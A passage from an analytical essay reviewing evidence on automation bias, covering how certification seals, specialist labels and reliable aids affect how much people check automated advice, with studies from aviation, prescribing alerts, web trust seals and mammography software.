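Poornima Madhavan and Douglas Wiegmann (2007) had participants screen images of luggage with help from an adviser, described as either a person or an automated system, and as either an expert or a novice. The adviser was right 90% of the time for some participants and 70% for others. At 70%, people relied less on the "expert" machine than on the "expert" person. They seem to have held the machine's errors against it more because they expected an expert machine to make so few. This fits the stronger disappointment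 with unreliable certified systems in *Certified But Imperfect*. In both cases, the label raised expectations, and users who saw the errors became more cautious than the label would suggest.

Product names can carry a similar message. In 2019, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research organization funded by American insurers, published a survey of about 2,000 drivers. It gave them the names of five driver-assistance systems, but not the carmakers, and asked what they thought was safe to do with each system. For Autopilot, 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with no more than 33% for any other system. Autopilot requires drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, whereas Super Cruise, one of the other four, is designed for hands-free driving on certain highways.

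The survey tells us more about checking than a trust rating does, because a driver who lets go of the wheel has given up part of the job of monitoring the car. But it collected opinions about safety and did not observe anyone driving. Many respondents had probably also heard of Tesla's Autopilot in the news, so its reputation may have influenced their answers as much as the word "Autopilot" itself.

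Specialist labels may have less effect when the adviser is a language model. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg had 1,502 American adults read fictional conversations in which someone asks for health advice. Depending on the group, the adviser was a human nurse, ChatGPT, or an "AI nurse" trained on medical data. The advice did not depend on who gave it. Dolan (2026) reports in *People trust human nurses more than AI* that readers rated the advice's credibility at 3.13 out of 5 when it came from the AI nurse and 3.21 when it came from ChatGPT, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Advice from the human nurse scored 3.53.

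The content of the advice mattered more than the specialist label. Readers rated advice that matched common expectations 3.46 on average and advice that did not 3.12, although both were medically accurate. The gap was wider when the question was whether chest discomfort needed emergency care. People who judge advice this way will check a surprising answer more closely, whoever gives it, but may accept a wrong answer that sounds familiar, such as one that misuses a real case.

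This result counts against the first premise, but it is less decisive for products sold to professionals. ChatGPT was famous and many participants had already used it, whereas "AI nurse" was a description without a brand, so any advantage of specialization had to outweigh that unfamiliarity. A lawyer who buys a research assistant from her usual legal publisher gets both a specialized tool and a familiar brand. The participants were also members of the public reading finished conversations about somebody else's health. Landrum and colleagues did not ask whether they could tell good advice from bad, or give them any way to look up the advice.

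One group of readers, those who were skeptical of doctors and confident in managing their own health, rated the AI nurse just as competent as the human one. Landrum describes this finding as exploratory and is running another study to test whether it holds. If it does, the same label could lower some readers' guard but not others', and an average across all readers would hide the difference.

### Do sealed products make fewer errors?

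Checking a product less because it has a certification seal can be sensible if products with the seal really are better. That depends on who applies for the seal and how hard it is to get. A seal that only good products can get is evidence of quality, but if almost anyone can get it, the sellers who gain most from it are those whose products would otherwise look doubtful.

Benjamin Edelman (2011) found this second pattern on the web, in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications and Search Results*. He compared websites that had a seal from TRUSTe, then the best-known issuer, with other popular sites. He used ratings from SiteAdvisor, a service that tested sites for problems such as spyware and spam. Of the certified sites, 5.4% were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the uncertified ones. A visitor who assumed that the seal halved the risk would have expected 1.25% of certified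 sites to be untrustworthy, less than a quarter of the actual share.

Economists call this adverse selection, because the scheme's rules attract the wrong applicants. It isn't inevitable. Edelman found that BBBOnline, a rival program with stricter requirements, certified sites that were somewhat more trustworthy than average. Three years later, TRUSTe settled charges by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) that it had skipped the promised annual review in more than 1,000 cases. Such episodes may have made consumers more careful. *Why so skeptical?*, by Lins, Greulich and colleagues, describes growing skepticism toward web seals.

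Website privacy seals are only loosely comparable to AI certification. The seals were fairly easy to obtain, while ISO/IEC 42001 requires repeated audits. A company that undergoes them may also be more careful in other ways, including some that make its product's answers more accurate. But better accuracy would only be a side effect, and a firm with a weak product and good paperwork can still pass the audits. Nobody seems to have repeated Edelman's comparison with certified and uncertified AI tools. That would require error rates for many products, and independent researchers have tested only a few.

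Scharowski and colleagues also point out that when a product lacks a voluntary seal, the buyer can't tell whether it failed the audit or never applied. A general-purpose model may lack a legal or medical certificate only because its seller never aimed at that market. A missing seal is therefore weak evidence that a chatbot is worse, even if a seal on another product is good evidence of that product's quality.

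No outside auditor checks vendor claims, though a regulator sometimes steps in later. In 2024 the FTC began Operation AI Comply, a campaign against deceptive claims about AI. One target was DoNotPay, which had marketed a chatbot as equivalent to a human lawyer without evidence. Blanchard and colleagues report that the company had to pay $193,000. They also cite Evolv, a maker of AI security scanners that settled with the agency, and say that it removed negative findings from a report it had commissioned. A buyer who sees only the published version of such a report cannot tell how the product did in the rest of the test.

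### The missing test

A seal could reduce checking without changing trust much, because it suggests that someone else has already done the checking. Blanchard and colleagues similarly argue that a company that markets its tool as already vetted invites users to treat the answers as checked. If the company also posts a disclaimer telling users to check, the marketing can cancel its effect.

In a June 2026 review, Blanchard and colleagues examine what is known about AI advisers that people encounter through an organization, such as a customer-service chatbot, a hospital's assistant or an employer's knowledge tool. They conclude that the evidence needed to tell whether these advisers make people less watchful does not yet exist. To find out, researchers would have to compare the advisers with an alternative, such as an ordinary web search or the sources a person would normally use.

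All 18 studies in the review's table examine reliance, but only six examine verification and only two examine skepticism. Many researchers tried to make people more skeptical or get them to verify answers, but recorded only whether they followed the advice. If fewer people follow wrong advice, they may have checked it or become suspicious of everything the AI produced. The studies varied features such as explanations, source links, expressions of uncertainty and politeness, but none varied a seal, a specialist label or the name of the company behind the tool.

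One of the 18 gives a reason to doubt that a small badge would matter much. Kıyak and colleagues showed some medical students the standard warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes, and it did not change how they took its diagnostic advice. Students who ignore a warning might also ignore a logo meant to reassure them. But professionals usually hear the seller's claims earlier, in a sales presentation or a training session, and may have made up their minds about the tool before they use it.

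*Certified But Imperfect* is not among the 18 studies, and its vigilance ratings were collected before use, so they would not show how much people actually check. A direct test would give lawyers or doctors identical answers, some of them wrong, under a chatbot's name, a specialist publisher's name and the same publisher's name with a seal. It would record which sources they opened, how many errors they found and how many remained in their finished work. Blanchard and colleagues recommend recording attempted and successful checks separately, because a label could affect either. Under the publisher's name, lawyers might open fewer links, which would lower their checking rate, or open just as many but read the cases less closely, which would lower their detection rate.

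In a study included in the review, Liu and colleagues planted plausible false information in a language model's answers and logged how 77 people used them for a quiz, a summary and a travel plan. Those who relied on the model too much tended to copy whole paragraphs and to skip reading the task at the start. Researchers could use the same kind of logging to test whether people behave differently when only the name at the top of the screen changes.

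## Do people check a reliable aid less? Evidence from cockpits

By the 1990s, computers in airliners followed the route, monitored the engines and announced faults, and psychologists used flight simulators to study whether pilots still checked the instruments themselves. Some experiments compared people with and without an automated aid, and others varied how well the aid worked. These experiments can test whether people check less when an aid usually works, and whether they miss more errors as a result. None changed only the aid's name or added a seal, so they can't show that a label has the same effect as a record of good performance.

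### A false fire warning

In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested 25 professional pilots of "glass-cockpit" airliners, in which computer screens have replaced most of the dials. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes the study's simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, with displays much like a Boeing 747-400's. The researchers planted failures that the automation did not announce, such as a new altitude from air traffic control that failed to load or a heading change that the aircraft did not carry out correctly. Each failure was visible on the displays, but the pilots missed more than half of them.

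These were omission errors. No comparison group flew the route without the automation, so the experiment can't show how many of these failures the pilots would have missed anyway.

The researchers also had the engine-monitoring system give a false fire message. Before the flights, they had reminded the pilots of five other indicators that could confirm a fire. Almost all the pilots shut down the engine. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that it would be safer to leave the engine running if nothing else pointed to one.

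Reacting to a fire warning within seconds isn't necessarily careless, because a real fire can become much worse during a long check and an airliner can fly with one engine off. But these pilots knew the rule and didn't follow it, even though their own answers show that they judged the shutdown to be the less safe choice.

Some pilots also remembered seeing other signs of fire that had never appeared. They may have filled in what they would normally expect to see before shutting down an engine. Surveys that ask professionals whether they verify AI output may be unreliable for the same reason. A lawyer who sincerely reports that she checked the citations may be remembering what she usually does.

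Aviation Today also mentions a separate study in which some crews had paper checklists and others had equipment that automatically sensed the aircraft's state. Of the crews with paper checklists, 25% shut down an engine, compared with 75% of those with the automatic equipment. Aviation Today does not say how strong the evidence of a fault was, so the figures don't show how many of the shutdowns were mistakes.

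### The same events with and without an aid

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published a cleaner comparison in 1999. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes the method in detail. Eighty students each completed eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map, and pressed other buttons when a gauge's needle entered a red zone.

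Half of the students had an aid that announced each event and told them what to do. The researchers warned them that the aid could miss events or give wrong instructions, but that the gauges and the map were always right. Across 100 events, the aid missed six and gave wrong instructions for another six. The other students did the same tasks without an aid.

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it didn't prompt them about, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Students with the aid also followed its wrong prompts 65% of the time, although the same screen showed a correct reading. Almost a quarter of them followed all six wrong prompts.

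People usually cite these figures, but the students with the aid still did better overall. They handled an average of 88.67 of the 100 events correctly, compared with 83.68 for those without it. The table shows where each group's errors came from.

| Events | Number | Average errors with the aid | Average errors without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid prompted correctly | 88 | 4.97 | 16.15 |
| Aid gave no prompt | 6 | 2.44 | 0.18 |
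| Aid gave a wrong prompt | 6 | 3.92 | About 0 (implied by the totals) |
| All events | 100 | 11.33 | 16.32 |

The aid prevented about 11 errors and caused about six. If it had failed in about 20 of 100 events instead of 12, and the students had kept responding in the same way, it would have caused about as many errors as it prevented. This estimate is rough because students would probably have been more careful with a worse aid, and because the researchers scored the six silent events more leniently, counting any response as a success, even a wrong button press.

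The third premise therefore holds in this experiment, since students who left the monitoring to the aid let through errors that others caught. But the result doesn't support the fourth premise, that the gain in accuracy is too small to make up for those errors. A tool can reduce the total number of errors even if omission and commission errors are very common when it fails.

The students underrated the aid. It announced 94% of events, but their average guess was 81%. They still missed events that people without the aid saw. Users of an AI product might similarly check too little even if they don't believe an exaggerated accuracy claim, because having a tool that detects problems is enough to change how they work.

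There is some evidence that a favorable opinion of the aid led students to make more errors. Those who believed more strongly that it helped them respond accurately missed more of the silent events (a correlation of 0.44) and followed more of the wrong prompts (0.59). But only about 40 students had the aid, and they gave their opinions afterwards, so some may have rated it highly because they had relied on it without noticing the errors.

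In a second experiment, with 144 other students, participants missed an average of 1.85 of six silent events and followed 3.25 of six wrong prompts. More than one group made these errors, and having a second crew member did not reduce them.

### Steady reliability and rare failures

An aid can also be more or less predictable. In 1993, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had people track a target, manage fuel and monitor an engine at the same time. Automation corrected most engine malfunctions, but participants had to step in when it did not. For some participants, the automation's reliability stayed at either 87.5% or about 56% throughout. For others, it switched between those two levels every ten minutes.

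After about 20 minutes, people with the constant automation caught about a third of its failures, whereas people with the varying automation caught about 82%. When monitoring the engine was their only task, people caught nearly all the failures with either kind of automation.

Competition for attention explains both results. Tracking a moving target needs constant correction, and any lapse is immediately visible. When automation is handling the engine, checking it usually reveals nothing to do. People have no reason to shift attention from tracking to the engine while the automation behaves predictably, but they do after a sudden run of failures.

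People missed about 67% of the automation's failures when its reliability was constant and 18% when it varied. By the net error formula, if the same detection rates applied, a tool with constant reliability would have to fail about 3.7 times less often than one with varying reliability to leave as few uncorrected errors. However, the experiment compared constant and varying reliability, not specialized and general tools.

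It is unclear whether an AI product's reliability is steady or variable. The model in *The Checking Problem* varied, doing far worse at reconciling accounts than at its other tasks. Such variation can keep users alert only if they notice it. A lawyer who never opens the links sees equally polished answers, so the tool will seem steady to her even if it does much worse on some questions than on others.

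In Molloy and Parasuraman's 1996 study, the automation failed only once in a 30-minute session. Many participants missed the failure when they had other tasks to do. Participants were also more likely to miss it if it came in the last ten minutes than in the first ten, even when they had only one thing to watch.

A single rare failure is hard to catch for several reasons. Someone who has repeatedly found a gauge normal expects it to be normal again, and may look less often or notice less when they do. Attention also declines during long periods of monitoring. And someone who misses a first failure learns nothing from it unless somebody tells them about it. Participants in the 1993 experiment could at least learn from the failures they caught.

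If people catch a smaller share of errors as errors become rarer, halving a tool's error rate does not halve the errors left in the work. An attentive lawyer will often be reminded to check a legal tool that gets one answer in five wrong, but almost never one that gets one in 500 wrong. The second tool may still be much safer, because there are so few errors to miss.

Laboratory participants have little experience with their aid, but complacency also occurs in experts, according to Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). The review concludes that simple practice doesn't overcome complacency, and that automation bias also affects both experts and beginners. Expertise may still make a difference, but it doesn't make people immune to either problem.

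Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments in a 2014 meta-analysis of what happens when people hand more of a job over to automation. More automation generally improved performance while it worked and tended to reduce workload. But when it failed, people did worse, and they knew less about what was going on. These problems were most likely when automation went from helping people interpret information to choosing what they should do.

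Many AI products have moved from interpreting to choosing. A research tool that lists relevant cases leaves the argument to the lawyer, while one that drafts the brief has already chosen which cases to use and how to interpret them. If the pattern carries over, lawyers should find it harder to notice a bad draft than a bad search result. But both specialized and general-purpose tools can draft briefs, so this distinction doesn't separate the two.

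### When is less monitoring a mistake?

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 that missing a failure does not prove that someone was complacent. A person can look at only one instrument at a time, so even someone who divides her attention perfectly will sometimes be looking at the fuel gauge when a fault appears on another instrument. To show complacency, researchers need to calculate how often such a person would look at the automated task, and then show that people looked less often.

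The objection is related to the rule for when a check is worth making, but it concerns attention from moment to moment. Monitoring less often than is optimal is a mistake even if no failure occurs.

By this standard, the planted failures in the 1998 pilot study are weak evidence of complacency, because nobody calculated how often the pilots should have looked at each display. The 1993 experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues has the same weakness, since it recorded whether people caught failures but not where they looked. The large difference between the constant and varying automation groups shows that the type of automation affected monitoring, but not which group was closer to the best strategy.

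Skitka's comparison partly answers the objection. A gauge stayed in the red for only ten seconds if no one responded, so even a sensible monitor could have missed it. But students without the aid caught 97% of the same events. They also kept the joystick symbol on target about as well as students with the aid and reported no more effort. So watching the gauges closely doesn't seem to have hurt their performance on the main task much, and students with the aid did not do measurably better on that task by watching less. Skitka did not, however, work out an optimal rate of checking.

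*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention. When applied to data from earlier participants, the model gave higher penalties to the monitoring of those with constant, highly reliable automation. This is the kind of evidence Moray and Inagaki asked for. A higher penalty could mean that people looked too rarely or too often, but the detection results make too rarely more likely.

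Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey measured checking directly in 2008. They had 24 people run a simulated industrial process with an aid that diagnosed faults. The researchers knew which readings a person had to open to verify each diagnosis, so they could count how many the participants opened. Participants opened too few to verify the aid's advice fully, and those who followed a wrong diagnosis had checked especially little.

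This study is the best support here for the third premise because it links skipped checks to wrong decisions in the same people. Its task is also more like using a legal research tool than watching gauges is, since participants had to open the evidence themselves. But some of the checks they skipped may not have been worth making.

### Recruiters with a better AI

The cockpit experiments mostly compare an aid with no aid, or one pattern of reliability with another. Dell'Acqua's later experiment with recruiters comes closer to the choice between two AI products, because it compares a better AI with a worse one. Its results are less clear than its title, *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, suggests.

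Each recruiter judged 44 job applications. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's mathematical skills, so Dell'Acqua could score every decision. Recruiters judged the first four without AI. They then did eight practice rounds with their AI, with feedback after each decision on whether they had been right, and 32 more rounds without feedback. They could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

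Besides the AIs that were right about 75% and 85% of the time, the study included a benchmark that was always right and a comparison group with no AI. The table gives estimates for the last 32 applications, adjusted for differences between the recruiters, and leaves out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

| AI | Recommendations followed | Seconds per application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
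| None | – | 20.2 | 72.3% |
| Right 75% of the time | 53% | 30.2 | 75.4% |
| Right 85% of the time | 74% | 18.8 | 74.4% |
| Always right | 85% | 18.8 | 84.8% |

Recruiters with the 85% AI were quicker than those with the 75% AI, but they spent about as much time as recruiters with no AI. The difference arose more because the 75% AI made recruiters work harder than because the 85% AI made them less attentive. Those with the 75% AI may have had to decide what to do about recommendations they doubted. The number of times recruiters clicked to open sections of an application did not differ reliably between the groups, so those with the 85% AI seem to have gathered about as much information as those with the 75% AI but thought about it for less time.

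The evidence that the better AI led to worse decisions is weaker still. When decisions count simply as right or wrong, the two groups differ by one percentage point, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). The difference is clearer only on a ten-point scale that combines each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it. Recruiters with the 75% AI scored about 7.4 and those with the 85% AI about 7.2 (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the adjustments).

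Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, further objects that the recruiters with the 85% AI lost accuracy by overriding it when it was right, not by relying on it too much. If they had accepted every recommendation, they would have been right about 85% of the time instead of 74%. Recruiters with the perfect AI also overrode it in about 15% of cases, even though they were told in their instructions that its recommendations were almost always correct.

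Low effort could still have played a part, since a recruiter who looks at an application briefly is more likely to override the AI for a bad reason. In that case, more checking would have helped only if the recruiter had also checked more carefully. A lawyer would make the equivalent mistake by replacing a correct citation with a wrong one after a hurried search.

The recruiters in the experiment also read something like a vendor claim. The instructions for the 85% AI said that it had performed "very well" and made "a few mistakes", and that the "vast majority" of its recommendations were correct. Those for the 75% AI said that it had performed "well" and made "some mistakes", and that the "large majority" were correct. Collins suspects that the words mattered more than the percentages and proposes giving the better AI the more modest description. If recruiters then took more time, the description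 would explain at least part of the effect.

The description, the stated accuracy and the actual accuracy all changed together. The practice rounds also let the recruiters see how good their AI was. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of a claim from the effect of a better product.

In 2026, HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* called the results "clear and striking" and presented them as a lesson for executives. The numbers don't justify that much confidence, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with different wording. In the nearest recent test, a 2025 study by Agarwal and colleagues, confident AI estimates reduced people's effort, but not by enough to cancel the benefit. Together, the two experiments moderately support the claim that people put in less effort with a better AI than with a worse one, but give little support to the claim that they end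 up making more errors.

### How far cockpits resemble offices

In *To Boldly Go Where AI Must Not Go Alone*, Lehle and Kaesmayr (2026) draw stronger conclusions from the cockpit research and apply them to expert work with AI. They argue that human monitoring cannot be the main safeguard, because the reliability that makes a tool attractive also makes people watch it less closely. In their view, neither training nor improving the tool can fix this, so people must do certain steps of the work entirely themselves. The paper is conceptual and offers no new data. Skitka's totals are a reason for caution about the argument, since people who monitored poorly still made fewer errors with an imperfect aid than without one.

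The findings about attention carry over best. Participants monitored less well when several tasks competed for their time, and a lawyer with three deadlines or a doctor with a full waiting room is in the same position. Checking an AI answer that is usually right, like glancing at a steady gauge, rarely turns anything up. It is reasonable to expect that these users will also come to check less, although the experiments can't show how much less.

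Checking also takes much more work in an office. In Skitka's experiment, the correct reading was always on the screen and the students knew they could trust it. A lawyer has to open and read a case, and she has no gauge to show whether she has misjudged it. If people follow wrong prompts when a check takes a second, they might do so more often when it takes ten minutes. But the students had only ten seconds when a needle was in the red, and a lawyer can usually take the ten minutes she needs.

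Many of today's products also fail more often than the automation in a modern airliner. Williams cites error rates of 17–33% for legal research tools, compared with 12% for Skitka's aid. At such rates, a lawyer who checks even some of the answers will soon find mistakes and may become more careful. The rare-failure effect will matter more as the tools improve, or on tasks they already do very well.

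Participants in these experiments mostly learned how reliable their aid was by using it, and the researchers usually told them that it could fail. With a label, users start with only the seller's promise of reliability, and the label's effect may fade once they have used the tool, as happened with the certificate in *Certified But Imperfect*. Cockpit research therefore supports the premise that people check less when they depend on an aid, but it does not show how much of that dependence a logo or a specialist name can create.

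Unlike most AI users, pilots are also required to follow checklists, cross-check each other and train regularly for equipment failures. Professionals without such routines could be more vulnerable than the pilots who shut down a healthy engine. But lawyers at a firm that requires a second person to read every cited case may check more consistently than students who volunteered for a simulator session to earn course credit.

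## Prescribing alerts and image-reading software: the net effect in medicine

Medicine has better measurements than aviation of how well professionals perform with an aid. Researchers can compare a prescription or diagnosis with a known right answer, and some have also logged whether the clinician looked anything up first. The aids in this research are specialized tools, and regulators had approved some of them. But as in the cockpit experiments, nobody compared the same advice with and without a certificate or brand label, so the results don't isolate the label's effect.

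### Right, wrong and missing alerts

Many hospital prescribing systems show an alert when a doctor orders a drug that could harm the patient. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) tested what happens when the alerts are wrong. They had 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree prescribe for nine fictional patients on a simulated system. Each patient's list of three or eight orders included one dangerous order, which the students were supposed to catch. They could open a standard drug reference from the same screen, and it contained what they needed to recognize the danger.

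For three of the patients, the alerts were correct. For another three, the system gave no alerts, and the researchers told the students so and advised them to use the reference. For the remaining three, the system failed to flag the dangerous order and flagged a safe one instead. The students' instructions described the alerts as "highly accurate" but occasionally incorrect, and told them always to double-check in the reference.

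| | No alerts | Correct alerts | Wrong alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed the dangerous order | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Withheld a safe drug | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |
| Opened the reference for the dangerous drug | 47.1% | 44.2% | 15.4% |

Students missed 49.1% of dangerous orders without alerts, 8.3% when the system flagged the order, and 77.8% when it failed to flag it. The net effect of the alerts therefore depends on how often the system fails. If it overlooks a share q of dangerous orders, students miss 8.3% × (1 − q) + 77.8% × q of them. They would catch more dangerous orders with the system than without it as long as q stayed below about 59%. Even if students missed every order that the system overlooked, the break-even share would be about 44%.

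False alarms reduce the benefit of alerts. Counting every kind of prescribing error, Lyell and colleagues recorded 320 without alerts, 132 with correct alerts and 597 with wrong ones. On those totals, alerts would stop reducing errors overall once they were wrong for about 40% of patients. The true figure is probably a little higher, because the researchers excluded more of the scenarios without alerts. A hospital system that was wrong that often would be very poor. As in Skitka's flight simulation, the aid clearly made people less vigilant but would still have reduced their errors at any ordinary failure rate.

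### What the students looked up

The last row of the table comes from a later analysis of the same experiment. Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019), in *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, used the system's logs to see which drug references the students had opened, excluding scenarios in which the researchers had interrupted them. When the system failed to flag the dangerous drug, only about a third as many students looked it up as when they had no alerts at all. This is direct evidence that an aid can reduce checking, because the logs recorded what the students did rather than how watchful they said they felt.

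Students who didn't open the reference made more errors. When the alert was missing, they missed the dangerous order 82.8% of the time, compared with 45.9% for those who did open it. The figures for false alarms happened to be the same, with students withholding the safe drug in 82.8% of cases if they hadn't looked it up and 45.9% if they had. The students chose what to look up, so the more careful ones may have checked more and also made fewer errors for other reasons. Lyell and colleagues nevertheless think it very likely that the reduced checking caused errors.

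Fewer lookups can't have caused all of the extra misses, though. In this analysis, the system's failure to alert students raised the share of dangerous orders they missed by 30 percentage points, from 47.1% to 77.1%. If lookups had fallen as they did but students had otherwise been as alert as they were without the system, they would have missed about 54%. Fewer lookups therefore explain about 7 of the 30 points, or about 12 if one does the calculation in the opposite order.

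Most of the damage came from students noticing less, whether or not they opened the reference. Among those who didn't open it, the share who missed the danger rose from 57.5% without an alert system to 82.8% with one that stayed silent. Without the system, many must have caught the danger from their own knowledge, and they seem to have used that knowledge less when the lack of an alert suggested that all was well. The net error formula leaves this out because it assumes that every unchecked error stays in the work. A study of lawyers that counted only opened links could miss the same loss of attention.

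Even without alerts, 35% of the students who opened the right reference page still missed the danger. In scenarios where students opened at least one reference, they spent an estimated 34% of their time on references when there were no alerts, 27% with wrong alerts and 18% with correct ones. The reduction with correct alerts did little harm and saved effort.

Students with little prescribing experience, no real patients and no time pressure are an imperfect guide to how doctors behave on a hospital ward. Doctors there also see many alerts that don't matter and often override them, so they may instead dismiss alerts that do matter. The evidence from hospitals points to a net benefit. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* cites one review that found fewer prescribing errors in hospitals with electronic ordering and decision support, and another that found fewer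 errors and less harm from drugs in emergency departments. However, electronic ordering also eliminates illegible handwriting, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the alerts.

### How often wrong advice misleads clinicians

In 2012 Kate Goddard, Abdul Roudsari and Jeremy Wyatt published a systematic review of automation bias, which Goddard's doctoral thesis presents in more detail. The review covered 74 studies, 30 of them about healthcare. Four were similar enough to pool. In three, clinicians read electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) with or without a computer's interpretation, and in the fourth, nurses looked for mistakes in orders for children's infusions. When the computer was wrong, the risk of a wrong decision was 26% higher than without the computer's advice (95% confidence interval 11% to 44%).

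Clinicians were wrong in 54% of the cases with bad advice and 42% of the cases without advice, so the bad advice accounts for only about a fifth of the wrong decisions made with it. The cases were hard, and most of the clinicians who agreed with the computer's mistake would probably have been wrong anyway. Counting every wrong answer that matches the tool's as automation bias would therefore exaggerate the problem several times over.

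A better measure is how often people give up a right answer after consulting an aid. Goddard found four studies that reported this, at rates of 6% to 11% of all cases. This rate alone can't show whether an aid is worth having, because aids also lead people to correct wrong answers. In one of these studies, doctors switched from a wrong diagnosis to the right one in 12% of cases and from right to wrong in 6%. In another, the share of correct answers rose from 29% to 50%, even though clinicians abandoned a correct answer in 7% of cases.

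Few of the healthcare studies reported how often the aid was right, so readers cannot tell whether 7% is a small share of the cases where the aid was wrong or nearly all of them.

Wrong advice does affect patients' treatment. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of electrocardiograms that a computer had wrongly labeled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs for heart rhythm or blood clotting. They rejected the computer's explicit diagnosis in the other three quarters, a much better record than the students had with missing alerts, which gave them nothing to disagree with.

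A favorable opinion of a tool seems to make users more likely to accept its errors. Kücking, Hübner and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in AI-Decision Support* (2024), asked 210 German nurses and physicians to judge from photographs whether the skin around a wound had softened from moisture. They judged six images alone and six with an AI's recommendation, which was wrong for half of those images. Nobody had told the participants that it could be wrong. On average, they agreed with about 39% of the wrong recommendations, and those who saw more benefit in the system agreed more often, even after the researchers allowed for differences in diagnostic skill.

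As in Skitka's experiment, participants gave their opinions only afterwards, so the link doesn't show which came first. Training made a larger difference. Clinicians with certified wound-care training agreed with 29% of the wrong recommendations, compared with 46% for those without it.

### Mammography software in tests and in practice

Computer-aided detection shows that an approved product can look much better in early tests than in routine use. The software searches a mammogram for possible signs of cancer and marks them for the radiologist. The FDA approved the first such product, ImageChecker, in 1998. Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, began paying extra for computer-aided detection a few years later, and its use spread quickly.

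One early test seemed to justify this. Freer and Ulissey (2001) studied 12,860 screening mammograms at an American breast center. Radiologists first read each one unaided and recorded their decision, then looked at the software's marks and could change their minds. With the marks, they found 19.5% more cancers and called back 7.7% of women for further tests, up from 6.5%.

This design counts every cancer found on the second look as a benefit of the software, but it can't show whether the first look was as careful as it would have been without the software. A radiologist who knows the marks are coming may search less thoroughly and miss more cancers on her first look. If the marks then lead her to some of those cancers, the software's measured benefit increases.

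*Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) looked at cancers that the ImageChecker software failed to mark. A British trial with 50 readers had found that the software made no significant difference overall, but the trial included too few of its misses to study separately. The researchers therefore assembled 60 new cases. Thirty had cancer, and the software had missed 20 of those, leaving nine images unmarked and marking only the wrong places on 11. Twenty readers from the earlier trial judged the cases with the software's marks, and 19 other readers judged them without.

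| Type of case | Right decisions with the software | Right decisions without it |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, marked correctly | 81% | 90% |
| Cancer, marked in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| Cancer, no marks | 21% | 46% |
| No cancer, marked | 92% | 87% |
| No cancer, no marks | 94% | 88% |

Six of the cancers were probably invisible on a mammogram. Excluding those six, readers recognized 33% of the unmarked cancers with the software and 54% without it.

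Alberdi and colleagues suggest that the readers had come to treat the absence of marks as a sign of health. ImageChecker placed about two marks on the average case, most of them false, so an image with no marks stood out. Some readers may have searched unmarked images less carefully, and others may have dismissed something suspicious because the software hadn't marked it. The designers had intended the marks to draw attention to possible cancers, not to offer a second opinion on something the reader had already found. The reassurance was useful for healthy women, since readers with the software called fewer of them back.

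The comparison probably overstates the harm. The researchers didn't assign readers to the two groups at random, and those with the software also recognized fewer of the cancers it marked correctly, where it is very unlikely to have misled them. That difference could be due to chance, or this group may have been more reluctant in general to call women back. The software also missed two thirds of the cancers, about twice its usual share, which readers who knew it from the earlier trial had no reason to expect.

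They don't seem to have noticed, either. Only ten of the 20 returned a questionnaire afterwards. Four of those ten thought the software had missed the same share of cancers as before, and five found its marks more useful than in the original trial.

Three years later, Fenton, Taplin and colleagues (2007) published the largest early study of routine use, *Influence of computer-aided detection on performance of screening mammography*. They analyzed mammograms from 43 American facilities, seven of which had introduced the software. According to NEJM Clinician, the data covered 222,135 women and 429,345 mammograms taken between 1998 and 2002. After the seven facilities adopted the software, the share of healthy women whom radiologists correctly cleared fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, or about 30 more false alarms per 1,000 healthy women. Contemporary OB/GYN's *Computer-aided detection reduces mammogram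 accuracy* reports that biopsies rose by 19.7%, while the cancer detection rate did not change.

Radiologists caught a slightly larger share of cancers with the software, but the difference could be due to chance. MDedge's *Computer-aided detection cut mammogram accuracy* reports that most of the increase came from carcinoma in situ, an early form that has not spread into the surrounding tissue.

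Fenton's results are bad for the software but offer little support for the argument that people stop checking. If radiologists had relied on the marks and searched less, they should have missed more cancers. The study mainly found more false alarms, which suggests that they followed up too many marks. Only about one mammogram in 180 in the study belonged to a woman with cancer, so at about two marks per mammogram, a radiologist would have to dismiss several hundred false marks for every cancer.

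Diagnostic Imaging's *Radiologists pan study critical of computer-aided detection* reports that many radiologists criticized the study's design and conclusions, although prominent critics agreed that misuse of the software was a worry. Only seven facilities used the software, so the result could depend heavily on how those seven worked. Radiologists who had just received it may also still have been learning which marks to ignore.

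Lehman and colleagues (2015) answered some of these objections in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, using newer, digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009. Radiologists read almost 500,000 of them with the software and about 130,000 without. By then the extra false alarms had gone. Radiologists correctly cleared 91.6% of healthy women with the software and 91.4% without it, and found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms either way. They caught 85.3% of cancers with the software and 87.3% without, a difference that could again be due to chance.

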